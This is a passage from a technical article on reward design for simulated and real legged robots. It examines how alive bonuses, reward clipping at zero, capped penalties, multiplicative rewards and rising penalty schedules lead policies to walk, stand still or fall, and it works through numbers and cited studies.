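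A bonus of 1 raises the reward per step to 1.6 for walking and 1.2 for standing. Walking is now worth about 107 and standing 120, so the robot does better to stand still. Both behaviours earn the same bonus at each step, but the standing robot collects it for longer. After discounting, it can expect 100 steps' worth of bonus, compared with about 67 for the walking robot. Each point of bonus therefore adds about 33 points more to standing than to walking, and the original 20-point advantage of walking disappears at a bonus of about 0.61.

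With the same step rewards, we can also ask how reliable a gait must be before walking beats standing:

| Bonus per step | Highest chance of falling per step at which walking still wins | Average time between falls at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1 second |
| 1 | 0.34% | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 0.08% | 26 seconds |

A bonus that is harmless for a skilled robot can therefore be too large for a learner. Under a bonus of 1, a robot that falls every 20 seconds should walk, since walking is worth about 146 and standing still 120. A robot that falls every four seconds should stand still. If it does, it gets no more practice at walking and may never become as reliable as the first robot. A penalty for each fall can also make standing still worth more than walking.

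The calculation also shows why it is risky to choose the bonus only by checking that the total reward is positive. For the beginner in the running example, a bonus of 0.3 was enough to make staying up better than falling. Raising it further makes falling even worse by comparison, but it also reduces the advantage of walking over standing.

### An algorithm that settled for standing

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, removed the alive bonus during training because their algorithm kept finding policies that stood still. Their policies were linear, meaning each torque was a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. The search randomly changed all the weights and ran an episode, then made the opposite change and ran another. After many such pairs, it shifted the weights towards the versions that scored higher, in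 proportion to the difference in score.

Such a search compares the total rewards of whole episodes, which early in training depend mostly on how long the robot stays up. A Humanoid that survives 100 steps longer gains 500 points from the bonus, while moving forwards at one metre a second for 100 steps adds only 125. With the bonus, the search found policies that kept the robots still for all 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues describe these policies as likely local optima. They argue that a robot has to risk early falls to learn to walk, and that the bonus discourages this.

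They therefore subtracted the bonus from the training reward and restored it only to evaluate the finished policies. Their best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest score reported at the time. In a larger test with 100 random seeds per body, the search succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on every body except Walker2d, where it succeeded 20 per cent.

The penalties were small compared with the reward for speed, so removing the bonus didn't teach these robots to fall. Without the bonus, a motionless Humanoid scores slightly below zero, one that topples forwards may score slightly above zero, and one that walks scores far more. With a dozen heavy penalties in the reward, removing the bonus could easily make falling the best option for a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk.

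The algorithm may matter because of where it adds randomness. PPO samples each action at random from a range around the policy's average output, which constantly disturbs the body, so the robot must learn to correct for this to stay upright. Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers included the bonus to help policies of this kind. Their own search randomises the policy's weights once per episode and adds no noise to the actions, so the robot can stand perfectly still. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which also learns a policy without randomness but adds noise to each action while gathering experience. A bonus of 1 helped, but a bonus of 5 still produced standing, so robots can learn to stand still even with noisy actions. Neither group compared the two kinds of noise on the same task, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

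The bonus also makes published scores misleading. Some researchers had counted Humanoid as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points, but a robot can reach the first threshold by standing still for half an episode and come close to the second by standing still for a whole one. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead. Reda and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the bonus out of their test scores.

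### Standing still without an alive bonus

Even without an alive bonus, the reward for matching a commanded speed can give a robot reason to stand still. In the ANYmal reward of Rudin and colleagues, a robot that stands still when commanded to walk at 0.5 metres a second gets about 37 per cent of the maximum for velocity tracking. If the command is 0.3 metres a second, it gets 70 per cent. When the command is to go straight, it also gets the full reward for turning correctly, because it isn't turning. Standing still carries little risk of falling and takes little effort.

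Discounting can produce the same behaviour, as it did for the robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* that waited and then sprinted. The robot had six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away, and it received the task reward only in the last second. Suppose that waiting incurs no penalty and that γ = 0.99 with 50 time steps a second. The robot can walk steadily for five seconds, or wait for four and then run for one. Without discounting, running gives the smaller total penalty only if its penalties per time step are less than five times those of walking. With discounting, the limit rises to about 17 times, because penalties four seconds ahead count only 13 per cent as much as immediate ones.

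As a remedy, the researchers added a stalling penalty. The robot loses 1 point (before weighting) at every step at which it moves slower than 0.1 metres a second while more than half a metre from the target. It can still arrive early and wait there without penalty. Such a penalty needs care because it makes standing still net-negative for a robot that cannot walk yet, and a fall would end the losses. Another term in the same reward probably helped with this. Early in training, the robot also earned points for any movement towards the target, and the program removed this term once the task reward reached half its maximum.

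A third example is a 2018 competition in which 425 teams had to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg, using 19 muscles. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition and its leading entries. In the second round, each step earned 10 points minus the squared error in velocity and a small penalty for muscle effort. The episode ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres. The 10 points worked like an alive bonus because the figure received them at every step until it fell, though the organisers didn't call them that.

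The requested speed started at 1.25 metres a second, so a figure that stood still had a squared error of 1.56 and earned 8.44 of the 10 points. The first round had used the same kind of formula, but with 9 points per step and a requested speed of 3 metres a second, so a figure that stood still had a squared error of 9 and earned nothing.

Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, found that the agents were satisfied with standing still. Aditya Bhatt, who finished eighth, likewise noted that the official formula encourages the agent to stay where it is. Both changed the reward they used in training, as did the third-placed team of Sergey Kolesnikov and colleagues and the sixth-placed team of Aleksei Shpilman and colleagues. With muscle effort and extra posture terms left out, their formulas value the two behaviours like this:

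| Training reward | Standing still | Walking at the requested 1.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Official formula | 8.44 | 10 |
| Ljungström: squared error times 8, capped at 12 | −2 | 10 |
| Bhatt: 10/(1 + squared error) | 3.9 | 10 |
| Kolesnikov: official reward minus 8, times 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Shpilman, first seven hours: 1 − squared error/squared target speed | 0 | 1 |

Ljungström deliberately made the reward for standing still slightly negative. This gives the figure a reason to fall again, but only a weak one, because the reward turns positive once it shuffles forwards faster than about 0.13 metres a second. Bhatt's formula lowers the reward for standing but can never produce a negative one, so the figure has no reason to end the episode. Kolesnikov's team subtracted 8 from the reward for a different reason. Their agent always received between about 7 and 10 points, which slowed learning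 significantly, and the subtraction gave it both positive and negative rewards. This is close to what Mania and colleagues did when they subtracted the bonus.

After seven hours, Shpilman's team switched to a much harsher formula that gave −1 for any step on which the official reward was below 9.5. They tested their reward changes separately from the extra inputs they gave the network. With the extra inputs alone, the simulated walker fell in 36 per cent of test episodes, and with the two-stage reward added, it fell in 21 per cent. The other three teams did not test their reward changes separately. All four final scores were between 9,852 and 9,947, and the teams also differed in their algorithms, networks and computing power, so the competition cannot show which formula is best.

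Other remedies for standing still change how episodes begin and leave the reward unchanged. Lance Rane, who finished seventh in the same competition, started each episode from a pose in a recording of human walking, often in mid-stride. When Rane turned this off, the agents still scored fairly well, but they did so by standing still.

Reda and colleagues used a similar method when their policy set target joint angles and a simple controller converted them into torques. Many policies for real robots, including ANYmal's, work this way. This setup makes standing easy to learn, because the network only has to output the same angles at every step and the controller holds the pose. On Walker2D, where the problem was worst, they first trained the policy from a wide range of starting poses, many of which it could not simply hold. After 180,000 steps they returned to the normal upright start.

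### When standing still is the right choice

For some robots, a designer may want standing still to earn more reward than walking. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot 40 centimetres tall to cross stairs, gaps and stepping stones using a single camera. The robot receives a commanded speed and turning rate, and a command to go forwards is the same whether there is pavement or a hole ahead. If the robot obeys every command, it will sometimes fall when it could have avoided falling by stopping.

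An alive bonus can rank survival above obedience in such cases. Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a gap. If it jumps and lands safely, it goes on walking for 0.6 per step plus the bonus b. If it refuses, it stands at the edge for 0.2 per step plus b. With no risk after the gap, jumping is better only if the chance of landing is higher than

(0.2 + b)/(0.6 + b)

Without a bonus, the robot should jump whenever its chance of success is above 33 per cent. A bonus of 1 raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a bonus of 5 raises it to 93 per cent. The bonus therefore makes a trained robot more careful, for the same reason that it stops a beginner from practising. A designer can choose the bonus by deciding how much risk the robot should take to follow a command, rather than by working out how much is needed to keep the total reward above zero.

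However, the bonus discourages only what the simulator counts as a fall. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version of their robot without vision. It got down the stairs in every trial by dropping onto each step and steadying itself, but the impacts dislocated one of its legs. A bonus for staying up doesn't discourage a gait like this, so the designer still needs to penalize hard impacts.

Recent training recipes for humanoid robots keep the alive bonus. *RuN* (2025) gives it a weight of 1, alongside a termination penalty of 200, for the Unitree G1 humanoid. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reduces the walking reward to a few terms, including the alive bonus, where earlier designs often had more than 20. The other terms reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalise extreme poses and abrupt actions. *Scaling Behavior Foundation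 Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which trains the robot to imitate recorded movements, also gives its survival reward a weight of 1.

Isaac Lab multiplies rewards by the length of the control step, as *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) explains, so these weights are not directly comparable to the bonus of 1 in Hopper. A weight of 1 adds only 0.02 per step, or at most 20 points in a 20-second episode. Comparing each bonus with the rest of its own reward is more useful. Gymnasium's Humanoid gets 80 per cent of its positive reward from the bonus when it walks at one metre a second. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, the five tracking terms have a combined weight of 4.5, so the survival reward makes up about 18 per cent of the positive total when tracking is perfect, and a larger share when it is not.

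Standing still is also a poor strategy when the robot has to follow a recorded movement. One of the five reward terms compares the positions of the robot's body parts with those in the recording. Once the recorded figure has walked half a metre away, a robot that stayed behind gets only about 6 per cent of that term's maximum.

But a bonus this small cannot keep the total reward positive, because the same formula subtracts 10 for every joint outside its permitted range. Even if the robot tracks the movement perfectly and receives the full survival bonus, one joint past its limit brings the sum of the weighted terms down to −4.5.

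## Clipping the total reward at zero: legged_gym and the code built on it

An alive bonus may be too small to keep the total reward positive. Positive clipping replaces every negative total with zero, so no step counts against the robot, however violently it moves, and the designer has no bonus to tune. It is a standard part of legged_gym, the training code that Rudin and colleagues released with their ANYmal paper, and the setting only_positive_rewards turns it on.

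According to a comment beside the switch in legged_gym's configuration file, the clip is there to avoid problems with early termination. The paper lists the reward's nine terms but does not mention the clip, so anyone who rebuilds the reward from the paper alone trains robots on a different objective.

### How the switch works

LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on legged_gym, keeps most of its conventions and runs on three simulators. Its documentation sets out the calculation in detail, mainly in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*:

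1. When training starts, the program drops every term whose weight is zero and multiplies the other weights by the length of the control step, 0.02 seconds.
2. At each control step, it computes every term, multiplies it by its weight and adds the result to the total. It also adds the result to a running sum for that term, which later appears in the training log.
3. If the switch is on and the total is negative, the program replaces the total by zero.
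4. It then adds the termination penalty, if the designer has set one.

The last step comes from LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, which places the termination penalty after the clip. As a formula, the step reward is

max(0, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) + termination penalty

where each r is a reward term and each w its weight. In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, the switch is on by default and the termination penalty has a weight of zero. Unless the designer changes something, the clip is the only protection against learning to fall.

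The program logs each term before it clips the total, so the logged terms can add up to a different reward from the one the robot learns from. For the beginner in the running example, they would add up to −0.2 per step. A designer might conclude that the reward encouraged falling, when PPO had received zero.

### The nine terms

How often the clip takes effect depends on the weights. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking* adapts the task by Rudin and colleagues to the much lighter Unitree A1. Its reward has ten terms, and their sum is also clipped at zero. The weights below have not been multiplied by the control step.

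| Term | Rudin and colleagues | MushroomRL |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded walking velocity | 1 | 1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −4 | −2 |
| Pitching and rolling rate, squared | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint motion, squared | −0.001 | −0.00000025 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| Changes in the joint targets, squared | −0.25 | −0.01 |
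| Number of collisions | −0.001 | −1 |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| Joints close to their limits | none | −10 |

Some rows are only roughly comparable. For joint motion, for example, Rudin and colleagues penalise both velocity and acceleration, and MushroomRL only acceleration.

With the paper's weights, and ignoring the term for long steps, vertical motion at 0.61 metres a second, the speed a body reaches after falling freely for two centimetres, cancels the full 1.5 points for tracking. With MushroomRL's weights, collisions matter more. If two parts of the legs other than the feet touch the ground, the robot loses 2 points and its reward for that time step is clipped to zero. A robot on its knees therefore receives the same reward whether it holds still or thrashes, and a third or fourth collision does not reduce the reward further.

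### Why falling stops paying, and when it only ties

With the clip on and no termination penalty, every step reward is zero or more, so the continuation value, which is a discounted sum of these rewards, cannot be negative for any policy in any state. Falling sets all later reward to zero, the lowest value that continuing can have, so falling is never strictly better than staying up, however large the penalties become.

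Martin and colleagues' theorem about non-negative rewards does not cover the beginner in the running example, because it requires an available action with a nonzero value. Clipping raises the beginner's step reward from −0.2 to 0, so staying up forever and falling after ten steps are both worth 0. Before clipping, falling scored about 18 points higher. Clipping removes that incentive to fall but adds none to stay up, and an untrained robot often falls even without an incentive.

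In practice, a beginner's reward varies from step to step, which can break the tie. Suppose it is spread evenly between −0.7 and +0.3, with the same average of −0.2. The clip turns the negative rewards into zeros and keeps the positive ones, so the average rises to +0.045. Staying up is then worth 4.5 and falling after ten steps about 0.4. But if the reward only varies between −0.3 and −0.1, every step still counts as zero and the tie remains. Small improvements in the robot's movement then leave its clipped reward unchanged.

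The first time steps with positive total reward probably come from moving less, since a robot that stands still can collect much of the tracking reward with hardly any penalties. Clipping may well teach the robot to stand before it can walk, and it does nothing to get the robot moving again. Unlike an alive bonus, it doesn't make standing more rewarding, because it leaves positive rewards unchanged.

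A termination penalty added after the clip also breaks the tie. The clipped rewards for continuing never total less than zero, so even a small penalty makes falling now worse than falling later or not at all.

### What the clip does to the objective

Clipping gives a step that totals −0.1 and a step that totals −5 the same reward of zero, so the robot can't learn from differences in penalties where they are largest. It can't learn from the task reward there either. A robot that doubles its task reward from 0.3 to 0.6 while losing 5 in penalties still receives zero for the step.

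Later steps can still provide a signal, because a robot that gets out of trouble sooner starts earning sooner. But the return then depends only on how fast it recovers. Suppose a robot stumbles and can recover in several ways, after which it walks for 0.6 per step indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, the options are worth:

| Response to the stumble | Return without the clip | Return with the clip |
|---|---|---|
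| Recover in 25 steps, at −0.5 per step | 35.6 | 46.7 |
| Recover in 20 steps, at −2 per step | 12.7 | 49.1 |
| Recover in 20 steps, at −10 per step | −133 | 49.1 |
| Fall at once | 0 | 0 |

The designer's formula ranks the gentle recovery first and ranks falling above the most violent one. With the clip, any recovery beats falling, as the designer intended. But the two rough recoveries now score the same, and both beat the gentle one because they are five steps faster. A policy trained this way may recover with torques that would damage a real robot, even though the penalties are meant to prevent that.

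The clip also favours uneven behaviour during normal walking, because penalties can never remove more than the task reward earned on a step. A gait that alternates between +0.7 and −0.9 averages −0.1 per step without the clip and +0.35 with it, so with the clip it scores higher than a steady gait that earns +0.2 on every step. Four points of penalty spread evenly over four steps that each earn 0.9 reduce all four to zero. If the same four points fall on one step, the other three keep their full reward, for a total of 2.7. Squared penalties normally discourage this concentration, since one large error is penalised more than several small ones, but the clip removes any further penalty once a step's total is below zero.

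Clipping can make the weights harder to tune. Rudin and colleagues report that their trained policies often dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low, and that they had to adjust the weights to get a policy fit for the real robot. A designer would normally increase the penalty for such a fault. With clipping, a larger weight strengthens the penalty on steps whose total reward stays positive, but it also pushes more steps below zero, where the penalty has no effect.

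The clip also cannot repair an objective that ranks falling above walking. When the penalties in the running example are four times as large, the best gait earns −0.3 per step. The clip raises this to zero, so the best gait, the clumsiest one and a fall all score the same. Any policy that earns a positive reward on an occasional step will outscore them, however badly it moves the rest of the time.

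### Measuring how much the clip removes

For any policy, the clipped return equals the original return plus the discounted amount of negative reward that the clip removes. Clipping therefore never lowers a policy's return, and leaves it unchanged if the reward is positive at every step.

If policy A beats policy B under the clipped reward, and the clip never takes effect while A is running, then A also beats B under the original reward. This is because A's return is the same under both rewards, and clipping never lowers B's return. So if A is the best possible policy under the clipped reward, it is also the best under the original. If the clip does take effect for A, B may beat A under the original reward, but by no more than the total penalty that the clip removes from A's return.

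A designer should record the share of steps on which the clip is active and the average amount it removes. A high share is normal at the start, when the robot thrashes, but it should fall close to zero as the gait improves. If the clip is still active on a fifth of the steps when training ends, the policy has learned from an objective noticeably different from the one the designer wrote, and the penalties are probably too heavy for the motion the robot needs. These measurements should be taken with PPO's random action noise turned on, because the training rewards are computed with that noise.

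Existing code stores most of what this requires. MushroomRL keeps the value of every term at every step before the clip, so a designer can add up the terms at each step and count the steps where the total is negative. LeggedGym-Ex keeps only each term's sum over the episode. Subtracting these sums from the reward the robot received, before any termination penalty, gives the total amount the clip removed but not the number of steps it affected.

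### Capping a single term

A more limited change is to cap one penalty and leave the other reward terms unchanged. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) tested this in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, on tasks where a machine has to reach a target position and stay there. The machines included the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum that must swing up and balance, and a Franka robot arm with seven joints.

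The reward in these tasks is a term that depends on the distance from the target, minus β times the squared speed of the joints. In the capped version, any squared speed above 4 counts as 4. The researchers trained policies with PPO and measured the longest uninterrupted time the machine stayed at the target, averaged over many test runs. The full and capped penalties below both use β = 1.

| Task | Speed penalty | Time at target | Average return target | Critic's mean squared error |
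|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | none | 6.87 s | 31.9 | 320 |
| Pendubot | full | 0.018 s | −928 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | capped | 5.72 s | −245 | 1,040 |
| Franka | none | 14.58 s | 94.5 | 0.5 |
| Franka | full | 0.008 s | −819 | 1,090 |
| Franka | capped | 9.46 s | −99 | 149 |

The return targets are the values the critic learns to match. Each row describes a single training run, but in the wider comparison, with five runs per setting, the cap also restored much of the performance lost to heavy speed penalties.

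Rare, very fast movements cause the damage. The critic learns by reducing its squared error, so one target that is off by 1,000 counts as much as a million targets that are off by 1. On the Pendubot, the most extreme targets were around −3 million with the full penalty and around −1,150 with the cap. With the cap, the critic's squared error fell by a factor of about 25,000 on the Pendubot and by a factor of seven on the Franka arm.

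With the cap, the average return target was still well below zero on both tasks, so the cap did not work by making the total reward positive. If a walking robot's episodes end when it falls, a reward like this could still make falling the better choice. Zhang and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why reward clipping helps in practice. It is good evidence that limiting extreme penalties helps the critic, and clipping the total should help in a similar way because it removes negative targets altogether. But they did not clip the total, so their experiment does not test the legged_gym switch.

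Capping individual penalties preserves more information on bad steps than clipping the total reward. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 in task reward, loses 3 for bouncing and loses 0.2 for torque. Clipping raises the total from -2.3 to zero, so small changes in tracking or torque make no difference. Capping the bouncing penalty at 0.5 instead gives a total of 0.2, and better tracking or lower torque still raises it. The cap removes only the difference between hard and very hard bouncing.

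If a designer caps every penalty, the total reward has a known minimum, so a large enough alive bonus can keep it from going negative. With ten penalties capped at 0.2 each, a bonus of 2 is enough, though a bonus that large may teach the robot to stand still.

Both machines did best with no speed penalty. A policy that overshoots the target later loses reward for its position, which is enough to teach it to brake. Penalties are still needed when the task leaves some of the motion unspecified. When Zhang and colleagues specified only the position and orientation of the Franka arm's hand, leaving one direction of joint motion free, the arm reached the pose but kept moving its joints. It met the speed requirement only 9 per cent of the time. A small speed penalty, with β = 0.001, raised this to 78 per cent and kept the arm at the target for about 15 seconds. In a walking reward, commands for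 speed and direction leave far more of the motion unspecified, so the penalties have to constrain the rest.

### The clip in later code

*MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of robot training environments, also clips the total at zero for robots that follow velocity commands. But it adds the termination penalty before clipping, so the clip can erase most or all of the penalty. In the running example, a skilled robot would lose at most the 0.6 it would otherwise have earned on the step when it fell, whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000. A beginner whose total was already negative would lose nothing on that step. The skilled robot would still lose about 60 points of future reward by falling, so it would have a good incentive to stay up, but the designer could not strengthen that incentive by increasing the penalty.

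Isaac Lab does not clip the total by default. A designer who copies weights from legged_gym into Isaac Lab loses the clip unless they add it themselves, and the robot may then learn to fall under the same weights. Zhang and colleagues' tasks run in Isaac Lab and have return targets hundreds of points below zero. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* includes an optional termination term that counts failures but not time-outs, which designers can add to the sum. *UniLab* (2026) also describes its reward for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, as a plain weighted sum multiplied by the control step.

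Suppose the terms of a robot's reward add up to −0.2 on every step, and the designer adds a termination penalty of 1 where the code has a place for one. The order of operations then determines what the robot receives:

| Code | Ordinary step | Step with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| LeggedGym-Ex | 0 | −1 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0 | 0 |
| MushroomRL | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Removing the incentive to fall does not prevent falls during training. Under a clipped reward, a robot that falls loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, which is very little early in training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward for the Go1 that combines a bonus for staying healthy with many penalties, and sets the total to zero whenever it would be negative. Its method switches to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a region the designer considers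 safe. In simulation, with ten runs per method, robots trained with standard PPO fell 21 times as often during training as robots trained with this method.

*Shape Your Body* splits its alive reward to avoid the tie between falling and staying up. Its program adds 0.05 to the sum before the clip and another 0.05 after it. The first 0.05 has no effect on a step whose sum is far below zero, but a robot still earns the second for staying up, even if every step is clipped. At γ = 0.99, the second 0.05 adds up to 5 points over an open-ended episode, compared with about 0.5 if the robot falls after ten steps.

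Clipping still leaves the robot unable to tell one clumsy movement from another when both earn zero. In the same reward, perfect tracking earns 3 points per step. The penalty for abrupt actions is 3 times the average squared change per joint. An untrained policy varies each action with a standard deviation of 1, so the squared change from one step to the next averages at least 2, which subtracts about 6 points. At full strength, this penalty alone would keep the reward at zero for most of the untrained policy's steps. The program therefore starts with all the penalties switched off and raises them as the robot improves.

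## Weakening the penalties until the robot can walk

Clipping the total reward at zero stops a robot from benefiting from a fall, but it gives the same reward to every step whose total would have been negative. Two other methods keep the penalties from outweighing the task reward early in training and still distinguish bad steps from worse ones. One multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow. The other starts training with weak penalties and strengthens them later.

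### A product instead of a sum

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, to run over flat ground, slopes and slippery plates. Their program adds up the positive terms and the penalty terms separately, then combines the two sums:

step reward = task reward × exp(c × penalties), with c = 0.2

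The penalties are zero or negative. If they are zero, the exponential is 1 and the robot keeps its whole task reward. As they become more negative, the exponential shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Ji and colleagues explain that this keeps the reward positive and so discourages the policy from ending an episode early. The reward can still be slightly negative if the robot tumbles when commanded to stand, because under that command a foot-timing term that they count as positive can drop to −0.09 per foot.

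Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, adopted the formula for a policy that lets an operator change a Unitree Go1's gait while it walks. They were concerned that if penalties overwhelmed the task reward, a robot might abandon its task or end the episode early. They give the constant as 0.02. With a task reward of 1, penalties of −10 then reduce the step reward to 0.82, and penalties of −50 reduce it to 0.37. With Ji and colleagues' constant of 0.2, the same penalties reduce it to 0.14 and 0.00005.

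In *Walk These Ways*, the constant that multiplies the penalties inside the exponential, c = 0.02, doesn't fit the weights printed beside it. Two terms with a weight of 0.08 per foot make the robot follow a commanded pattern of footfalls. A robot that got all four feet wrong would lose 0.32 points, which would lower its reward by less than 1 per cent. Yet the trained policies reached 96 to 98 per cent of the maximum on these terms, which would be surprising if the terms affected the reward so little. If the program divided the penalties by 0.02 instead, a single collision, with a weight of 0.02, would cut the reward to 37 per cent of its value, and the results would be easier to explain. Anyone who reuses the formula should calculate the exponential for a typical step before training.

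Both policies worked on real robots, and the Mini Cheetah reached 3.75 metres a second. Neither paper trained the same robot with an ordinary sum for comparison, so their results don't show whether the product works better.

### What a penalty costs under the product

In a sum, one point of penalty always costs one point. In the product, it removes a fixed share of whatever the robot is earning, about 2 per cent at c = 0.02 and 18 per cent at c = 0.2. A robot that earns little therefore has little to lose:

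| Robot | Task reward | Penalties | Sum | Product, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the command smoothly | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Follows the command, thrashing | 0.9 | −5 | −4.1 | 0.33 |
| Ignores the command, hardly moving | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ignores the command, thrashing | 0.02 | −5 | −4.98 | 0.007 |

Under the sum, thrashing lowers each robot's reward by 5 points. Under the product, it lowers the reward by 0.57 for the robot that follows the command and by 0.013 for the one that doesn't. This helps a robot early in training, because it can first find any movement that earns task reward and then smooth it out as the penalties grow.

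The same property is a drawback when a trained robot loses its balance. Suppose the stumbling robot from the discussion of clipping earns 0.1 in task reward per step while it recovers and then returns to the skilled gait. At c = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the gentle recovery takes 25 steps and has a return of 67.9. The rough and violent recoveries take 20 steps each and have returns of 70.5 and 69.6. The product gives the violent recovery a lower return than the rough one, which the clip cannot do, but it still puts both above the gentle recovery because they are faster. Damaging torques reduce the return very little during a recovery because the robot is earning almost no task reward then.

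The product can also reverse the ranking of two steady gaits:

| Gait | Task reward | Penalties | Sum | Product, c = 0.02 | Product, c = 0.2 | Product, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Rough | 0.9 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The summed reward is higher for the careful gait, and it ranks the rough gait below falling. With the product, the rough gait earns more unless c is above about 0.29. The value of c therefore determines how much rough motion the robot can trade for better tracking, and a designer who copies penalty weights from a summed reward has to choose that tradeoff again.

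Because the reward stays positive, the product gives walking a higher return than falling even when the sum does not. With penalties four times as large as in the running example, the best gait has a return of −30 under the sum. Under the product with c = 0.2, the same gait has a return of about 71, while flailing for ten steps and then falling has a return of about 2. But the product is a different objective from the sum, and it applies throughout training.

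A robot can still earn much of its reward by standing still. Ji and colleagues give up to 3 points for matching the commanded velocity and up to 3 for matching the commanded turning rate. When the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre a second, a robot that stands still gets 4.1 of these 6 points. A robot that follows the command perfectly earns more than that only if its penalties stay below about 1.9 points, which may be difficult early in training. Training starts with forward commands of at most 1 metre a second and gradually raises the limit to 3.5. At 3.5 metres a second, standing still earns almost nothing for velocity, so a robot that follows the command perfectly earns more as long as its penalties stay below about 3 points.

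### Penalties that start small

A schedule keeps the same sum of reward terms but multiplies the penalties by a coefficient, k, that rises during training. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used one to train an ANYmal. They had found that weak penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural motion, while strong ones produced a robot that stood still, because standing is a good local optimum when motion is heavily penalized.

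Their program multiplies every cost except the velocity-tracking terms by k. It starts at k = 0.3 and, after each update of the policy, raises k to the power 0.997:

new k = (old k)^0.997

A number between 0 and 1 grows slightly when raised to a power just below 1, so k slowly approaches 1 without passing it. It is 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. Hwangbo and colleagues chose the starting value to prevent the robot from standing still, and a designer can check whether it does so within the first hundred updates. They chose the rate so that k would end between about 0.9 and 1, and they suspect that many other steadily rising schedules would work as well.

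The schedule dealt with standing still, and to deal with falling, Hwangbo and colleagues changed the shape of the tracking term. They note that the usual penalty, equal to the size of the velocity error, is so large early in training that falling becomes the more rewarding strategy. They replaced it with a bell-shaped reward, like the tracking terms that Rudin and colleagues later used, so a robot that tracks badly early in training gets little reward from this term but no penalty.

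The trained ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres a second, 25 per cent faster than the robot's previous record. In a separate test of following commands, a policy trained in the same way used less torque than the best existing controller. The penalties therefore had their intended effect by the end of training. But the paper gives no results from a run without the schedule, so it doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

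### What a finished schedule can cure

Once k reaches 1, the reward is exactly the one the designer wrote. The schedule has changed which policies the robot tried on the way, but not how the final formula ranks them. Whether that is enough depends on whether the robot was in a learning trap or had a wrong objective. The running example, with γ = 0.99, shows the difference:

| Behaviour | Return at k = 0 | Return at k = 0.5 | Return at k = 1 |
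|---|---|---|---|
| *Original penalties* | | | |
| Beginner stays up | 30 | 5 | −20 |
| Beginner falls after 10 steps | 2.9 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| Skilled gait | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| *Penalties four times as large* | | | |
| Best possible gait | 90 | 30 | −30 |
| Beginner falls after 10 steps | 2.9 | −6.7 | −16 |

With the original penalties, the beginner scores higher by staying up than by falling at k = 0, and it can practise until it finds the skilled gait. When k reaches 1, that gait still scores far higher than falling, so the robot has no reason to give it up.

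With penalties four times as large, the robot also learns to walk, because the two objectives are identical at k = 0. But the best gait's total reward falls to zero at k = 0.75, and from about k = 0.86 the robot scores higher by flailing for ten steps and falling. If the schedule continues to 1, the objective again favours falling, even for a robot that has learned to walk well. A designer could stop at k = 0.7 to keep the robot walking, but that would permanently reduce all the penalties by 30 per cent.

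Completing the schedule does not guarantee the best gait either. A robot that has learned to walk with almost no penalty on torque may settle into a jerky gait that small changes cannot smooth out. Hwangbo and colleagues started the schedule at 0.3 instead of zero, which gives the robot some incentive to move efficiently from the beginning.

### When the penalties overtake the robot

Raising k too early puts the robot back in the learning trap. The beginner's reward per step is 0.3 − 0.5k, which is negative once k passes 0.6, so a robot that still walks that badly gets more total reward by falling. If the robot has improved by then to 0.6 − 0.4k per step, its reward stays positive all the way to k = 1.

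A schedule based only on training time gives these two robots the same penalty strength. *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024), which trains a single policy for many legged robots, raises the penalties linearly from zero to full strength over 15 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot. On the longer schedule, k reaches 0.6 after 12 million steps, however well or badly the robot is walking. Hwangbo and colleagues' schedule also depends only on the number of updates.

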